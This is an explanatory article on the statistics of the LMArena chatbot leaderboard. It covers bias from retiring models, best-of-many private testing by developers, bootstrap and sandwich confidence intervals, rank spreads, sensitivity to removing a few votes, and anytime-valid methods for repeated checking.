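Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Open-weight models (87.8%) and fully open-source models (89%) were more likely to have almost stopped appearing than proprietary ones (80%).

Singh and colleagues simulated how removing a model could affect the ranking. Four models played 1,000 battles mostly on one type of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model D lost 90% of its battles with model B on the first task but won 80% on the second. When D was removed after the first phase, it ranked too low compared with the simulation in which all four models stayed, because its poor early results still counted and it had no later battles to offset them. The ranks of the other models changed too.

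Reweighting doesn't solve this problem. It can give D's battles more weight, but they are still battles on the old mix of tasks.

A second simulation had seven models and 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the true order when any two models could meet, but put four of the seven in the wrong order when some pairs could not. If such restrictions split the models into groups with no battles between them, the votes cannot determine how the groups compare. If a chain of battles still connects all the models, more votes would eventually correct the order, because the simulated win rates followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The first simulation is therefore the more serious warning for the Arena, where the mix of prompts changes. English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025.

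LMArena did not respond to the simulations, but it promised to explain model retirements more clearly and to mark retired models. Under the 2026 policy, it keeps a public list of these models.

### Choosing the best of several private versions

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under false names and then decide which version to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because they identified each model's developer mainly by asking the model who made it.

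If all the versions are equally good, the one with the highest score was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues simulated this by drawing scores around an average of 1200. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10. LMArena correctly objected that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points.

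LMArena estimated that the best result from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would be about 11 points too high. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A model with 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would on average score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if there are ties. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum in the 2026 policy, the best of 27 versions would score about 22 points too high.

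Cohere also submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals, of roughly 20 points either way, overlap. Chance would often produce a gap this large, so a developer who can choose between two such scores benefits by picking the higher one.

As new votes arrive, they shrink a rating boost that came from luck, but not one that came from a real difference between versions. If a model's first 3,000 votes give it an 11-point boost and it then receives 3,000 unbiased votes, about half the boost remains. Two different versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, a gap that is harder to explain by chance. LMArena sees a benefit in letting developers find their best model by testing several versions. Singh and colleagues see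 a risk that developers will choose the version that suits the Arena over one that is better in general.

Related versions of a model may also be too similar for 27 tests to count as 27 independent chances. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 correlated versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. Their main analysis covers benchmarks where every version answers the same questions. On the Arena, each version gets its own prompts and opponents, so the chance errors in their scores are probably closer to independent, even if the versions' real abilities are very similar.

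LMArena denied that it favoured large companies. It said that any developer could test private versions, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic labs. They asked LMArena to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time, and to publish every score.

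Arena adopted neither proposal. Its 2026 policy still lets developers test multiple private versions, as capacity permits, and withdraw them. Arena had earlier offered to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September 2025 it went further and began applying a "preliminary" label to the score of any model it had tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes came in.

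## Confidence intervals and ranks

An Arena score is an estimate from one sample of votes, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. Arena therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score and uses the intervals to work out which ranks a model could have.

### The bootstrap

When LMSYS moved to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, it kept the bootstrap but applied it to the new fit. With N votes on record, the procedure is:

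1. Draw N votes at random with replacement.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to this sample and record each model's score.
3. Repeat many times.
4. For each model, take the range that holds the middle 95% of its recorded scores.

Redrawing the votes simulates collecting new ones. If a model won 60 of 100 battles, its win rate typically varies by about 5 percentage points from one redraw to the next. If it won 6,000 of 10,000, the variation is about half a point. An interval therefore narrows with the square root of the number of votes. In December 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had 15,974 votes and Perplexity's PPLX-7B-Online had 1,041. If both models faced similarly matched opponents, PPLX-7B-Online's interval would be about four times as wide.

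LMSYS did find wider intervals for new models with few votes. The noise of single online Elo passes had largely hidden this difference.

For its 2024 paper, LMSYS tried the pivot bootstrap, which flips the range of redrawn scores around the original estimate. If a model scores 1100 and the middle 95% of its redrawn scores runs from 1090 to 1115, the pivot interval runs from 1085 to 1110. The reasoning is that if redrawn scores tend to be higher than the estimate, the estimate is probably higher than the true score too.

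### The sandwich formula

The sandwich formula gives the uncertainty from a single fit. For each battle, let x be the row of numbers that identifies the two models (+1, −1 and zeros), p the predicted probability that the left model wins, and y the result, with ½ for a tie. Then

H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

G = Σ (y − p)² x xᵀ

V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls as the scores move away from the best fit. G measures how much the actual results vary around the predictions. The formula is called a sandwich estimator because G is between two copies of H⁻¹. One score has to be fixed, for example at zero, because otherwise H has no inverse. The square roots of the diagonal entries of V are the standard errors, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of each score.

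The usual formula is V = H⁻¹. It works if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and every battle ends in a win or a loss, because G and H are then equal on average. With ties, they are not. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the fitted p is 0.6 and the gap is 70 points. H is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 1/√24, or 0.204, and an interval of about ±70 Arena points.

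For the sandwich, each win adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to G, each loss adds 0.36, and each tie adds 0.01. The total is 19, so the variance is 19/24², the standard error is 0.182, and the interval is about ±62 points. This is narrower than the usual formula's interval because a tie, scored as ½, is close to the predicted 0.6, whereas the usual formula assumes that every result is 0 or 1. The bootstrap would give nearly the same interval as the sandwich, because it redraws the actual votes, including ties. With 5,000 wins, 3,000 losses and 2,000 ties, the intervals would be ten times narrower, at about ±7.0 points for the usual formula and ±6.2 for the sandwich.

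### Which method the leaderboard used

In one comparison of the bootstrap and the sandwich, LMSYS replayed 213,576 real votes and recomputed the intervals as the votes accumulated. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable than the bootstrap intervals in small samples, and they became narrower in large ones. Both always contained the scores from the full set of votes. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because those scores came from the same votes and LMSYS had widened both sets of intervals to cover all the models at once.

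The simulations were a better test because the true scores were known. LMSYS drew the scores from a beta distribution, generated votes from them, and counted how often the intervals contained them. Both methods came close to the intended coverage, with intervals of nearly the same width. However, LMSYS ran only 20 trials per setting in its main coverage simulation. It also generated the votes from the Bradley-Terry formula itself, so the results don't show how well either method works when the formula is wrong.

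The sources conflict about which intervals Arena used. In the 2024 paper, LMSYS wrote that it had chosen "to deploy the sandwich intervals" because they were smaller in large samples. But Arena wrote in its changelog on 23 July 2025 that it had computed its intervals by bootstrapping "up until now". The changelog is probably right about the public leaderboard, because LMArena lists closed-form intervals as a replacement for the bootstrap used in its older public code, and Huang and colleagues describe the site's ranks as based on bootstrap intervals. The choice made little difference to readers, because the two kinds of interval often looked the same.

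### The change of July 2025

The July 2025 method uses the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a class of estimators that includes maximum likelihood. The theorem gives a closed-form equation for the variance, which for this kind of fit is the sandwich formula. Arena found that the new intervals were very close to bootstrapped ones and took a fraction of the computation.

The intervals on the site nevertheless became wider, because Arena introduced its improved reweighting at the same time. Suppose models A, B and C are equally strong. B has met A and C 1,000 times each, but A and C have met only 100 times. An unweighted fit estimates the gap between A and C mostly from their battles with B, and its 95% interval is about ±28 points. With reweighting, the 100 direct votes count as much in total as the 1,000 votes for each of the other pairs, so their noise matters more and the interval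 grows to ±47. Even the interval for the gap between A and B grows from ±21 to ±28.

Arena warned that wider intervals would produce more ties in the ranking, especially on boards with fewer votes, such as the one for vision.

### The 2024 approximate rank

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models with higher true scores. Since a rank depends on every model's score, one bad interval can make several ranks wrong. LMSYS therefore began with a region that contains all the true scores at once with 95% probability:

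(ξ̂ − ξ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (ξ̂ − ξ) ≤ χ²

Here ξ̂ is the list of fitted scores, V is the sandwich variance of those scores, and ξ is any candidate list of true scores. χ² is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of models minus one. The region is an ellipsoid, and each model's interval is the range of its scores within that ellipsoid.

This correction widens the intervals as the number of models grows. For two models, the interval extends the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For 50 models, roughly the number in the early data, it extends 8.1 standard errors, about four times as far. A simple Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance equally among the models, would need only about 3.3. LMSYS acknowledged that its correction was conservative and reported intervals both with and without it.

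The approximate rank of model m is then

1 + the number of models whose lower end is above m's upper end

With at least 95% probability, no model gets a rank worse than its true rank. The guarantee is one-sided, so a model can easily get a rank better than its true one, and many models can share first place. A model with few votes even gets a better rank because its interval is wide, which leaves fewer models clearly above it.

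### Raw rank and rank spread

In *LMArena's Ranking Method*, Arena replaced this single rank with two figures. The blog index of LMArena (2026) dates the post to 14 November 2025. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best rank that the intervals allow to the worst. The best rank uses the same formula as the 2024 approximate rank, and the worst rank is

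1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above m's lower end

The Arena-Rank post includes scores and intervals for ten models, fitted to data that LMArena released in July 2025. Applying the formulas to these ten gives the following spreads:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1124.07 | 1117.61 to 1130.53 | 1 | 1 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1097.88 | 1082.00 to 1113.77 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
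| grok-4-0709 | 1093.34 | 1078.44 to 1108.25 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.39 | 1072.86 to 1085.92 | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078.14 | 1071.33 to 1084.94 | 5 | 2 to 9 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1074.80 | 1064.55 to 1085.05 | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| deepseek-r1-0528 | 1074.48 | 1067.19 to 1081.78 | 7 | 3 to 10 |
| grok-3-preview-02-24 | 1071.28 | 1063.70 to 1078.85 | 8 | 3 to 10 |
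| llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental | 1067.21 | 1059.38 to 1075.04 | 9 | 4 to 10 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1061.26 | 1055.31 to 1067.22 | 10 | 6 to 10 |

The interval for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 runs from 1082.00 to 1113.77. Only gemini-2.5-pro has a lower end above 1113.77, so the best possible rank is 2. Five other models have upper ends above 1082.00, so the worst possible rank is 6. DeepSeek-R1's upper end is about 0.2 points too low to make it a sixth. On the full leaderboard, the worst possible ranks could be worse, because models outside the top ten may have wide intervals.

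Under the 2024 formula, five of these ten models would share second place. gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 would be one of them, but DeepSeek-R1, only 0.3 points behind it, would be third because its interval is narrower. The spread makes these ranks easier to interpret because it shows both the highest and lowest rank each model could have.

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is a looser test than requiring their confidence intervals to overlap. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro have intervals that don't overlap, but their rank spreads share ranks 3 to 6.

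### Many comparisons and overlapping intervals

The published intervals do not seem to correct for the number of models. In the Arena-Rank example, the variance of gemini-2.5-pro's score is 10.85, so its standard error is 3.29 points. Its interval extends 6.46 points either way, which is 1.96 standard errors, and the other nine intervals use the same multiple. The 2024 guarantee for all the ranks at once therefore does not apply to rank spreads calculated from these intervals.

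Requiring that intervals not overlap partly makes up for this. If two models' scores have equal standard errors, their intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.41 times that of each score, so the difference must exceed about 2.77 times its own standard error. For two truly tied models, this happens by chance about 0.6% of the time. With eight tied models, the chance that at least one pair separates is about 10%.

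The same strictness means that overlapping intervals do not prove a tie. The March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.5 points more than o3, and their intervals overlap. Ignoring any covariance between the two scores, the standard error of the difference is √(65.67 + 11.09), or 8.8 points. The gap is 2.1 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 36 points. The difference would be significant if this were the only comparison, but it is weaker evidence when a reader picks this pair from the 45 in the table.

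*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) argues that ranks need confidence intervals for the differences between models' scores. It notes that ranks based on a separate interval for each score can be too cautious or can fail to reach the stated confidence level. For example, if a fit fixes a rarely shown model's score at zero, every other model's interval includes the uncertainty about that model, even if the order of the others is clear.

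Even so, some of the uncertainty on the site is real and large. Sargent and colleagues found that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. A category leaderboard uses only the votes on matching prompts, so its intervals are wider than those on the overall board.

Sargent and colleagues propose to narrow such ranges by adding an AI judge's predictions for unrated answers and using the human votes to correct the judge's bias. The method gives the judge less weight when its predictions are poor. In simulations, it cut the cost of reaching a given precision by up to 53%.

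### What the intervals leave out

The intervals reflect only the error from using a limited sample of votes. They don't account for later changes in users or prompts, or for the advantage of choosing the best of several private variants. The standard calculation also treats each vote as independent. By January 2024, LMSYS had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 per user. If users have consistent tastes, the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

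Users may also misjudge answers in a consistent direction. LMSYS asked graduate students to fact-check and relabel a sample of battles. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the comparisons according to Arena users, but 89.4% and 86.9% according to two of these experts. Those rates correspond to leads of about 254, 370 and 329 points, respectively. The sample was small, but if the difference is real, more votes from the same kind of users would narrow the interval around the users' figure without removing the difference.

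The size of a lead can also depend on the prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 55,000 Arena comparisons to estimate how five models' strengths vary with prompt length. The estimated order changed as prompts got longer, and beyond a certain length the data no longer supported a clear order among several of the models. A model's average score can therefore have a narrow interval even when its strength on a particular kind of prompt is much more uncertain.

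### Dropping the most influential votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the scores to check the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th) in the other. Removing three votes changed the top five.

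Losses like these have the most influence because the losing model was favored to win. Suppose a model has 5,000 battles with an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, and it loses one that it had a 90% chance of winning. Removing that loss raises its score by about 0.16 points. Removing two such losses raises it by about 0.3 points, compared with a standard error of about 5.5. Two votes can thus reverse the order of two models only if their scores were almost equal, and the confidence intervals should already show that the order is uncertain.

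Sampling error comes from chance in which votes the site collects. Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove based on their effect on the ranking, and removing two at random would rarely change the leader. Ten times as many votes in the same proportions would reduce the standard error by a factor of about 3.2, but removing the same worst-case fraction of votes would move the scores just as far.

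The other leaderboards in the study were less sensitive. Changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes on the Arena's vision board and 61 of 24,469 on its search board. On MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better prompts and more careful judges explain the difference. But MT-Bench also has only six models, and any ranking is easier to change when the top scores are close.

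Intervals do not fully remove the problem. In some of the datasets, the bootstrap-based ranking had a single leader that no longer held first place alone after a small fraction of votes was removed. Any ranking with a sharp cutoff will have cases like this near the boundary.

### Checking the leaderboard repeatedly

A 95% interval has its stated error rate if someone computes it once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. Arena updates its leaderboard continually, and readers notice when a model takes the lead. Each update is another chance for the intervals to show a difference between two models when none exists.

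*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measured this effect for ordinary benchmarks, where all the models answer the same questions. It simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times in each run. Standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% of runs with one statistical test and 51% with another. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. When the models' accuracies differed by steps of 0.4 percentage points, the rates over 200 checks fell to 4.6% and 11.7%.

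These figures don't apply directly to the Arena, where models face different prompts and opponents. But the cause is the same, and the risk is probably greatest among models that are nearly tied.

An anytime-valid method keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. One such method treats evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that model A is better than model B. If A is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check after every result and declare A better only if the wealth reaches 20. Khosravi and Huo's method extends this idea to whole rankings. In the simulation with six tied models, it produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

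*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced SERPANT, a method for battles. It runs a test of this kind for every ordered pair of models and chooses new battles tournament-style, focusing on the models that are hardest to separate. As Khosravi and Huo explain, it uses a Bonferroni correction to cover all the pairs. At an overall error rate of 5%, the gambler's wealth must reach 1,800 units for ten models and 198,000 for a hundred. Wealth grows exponentially when one model really is better, so at a steady growth rate, reaching 198,000 takes only about 1.6 times as many battles as reaching 1,800. There was no mention of any anytime-valid method in Arena's changelog through late October 2026.
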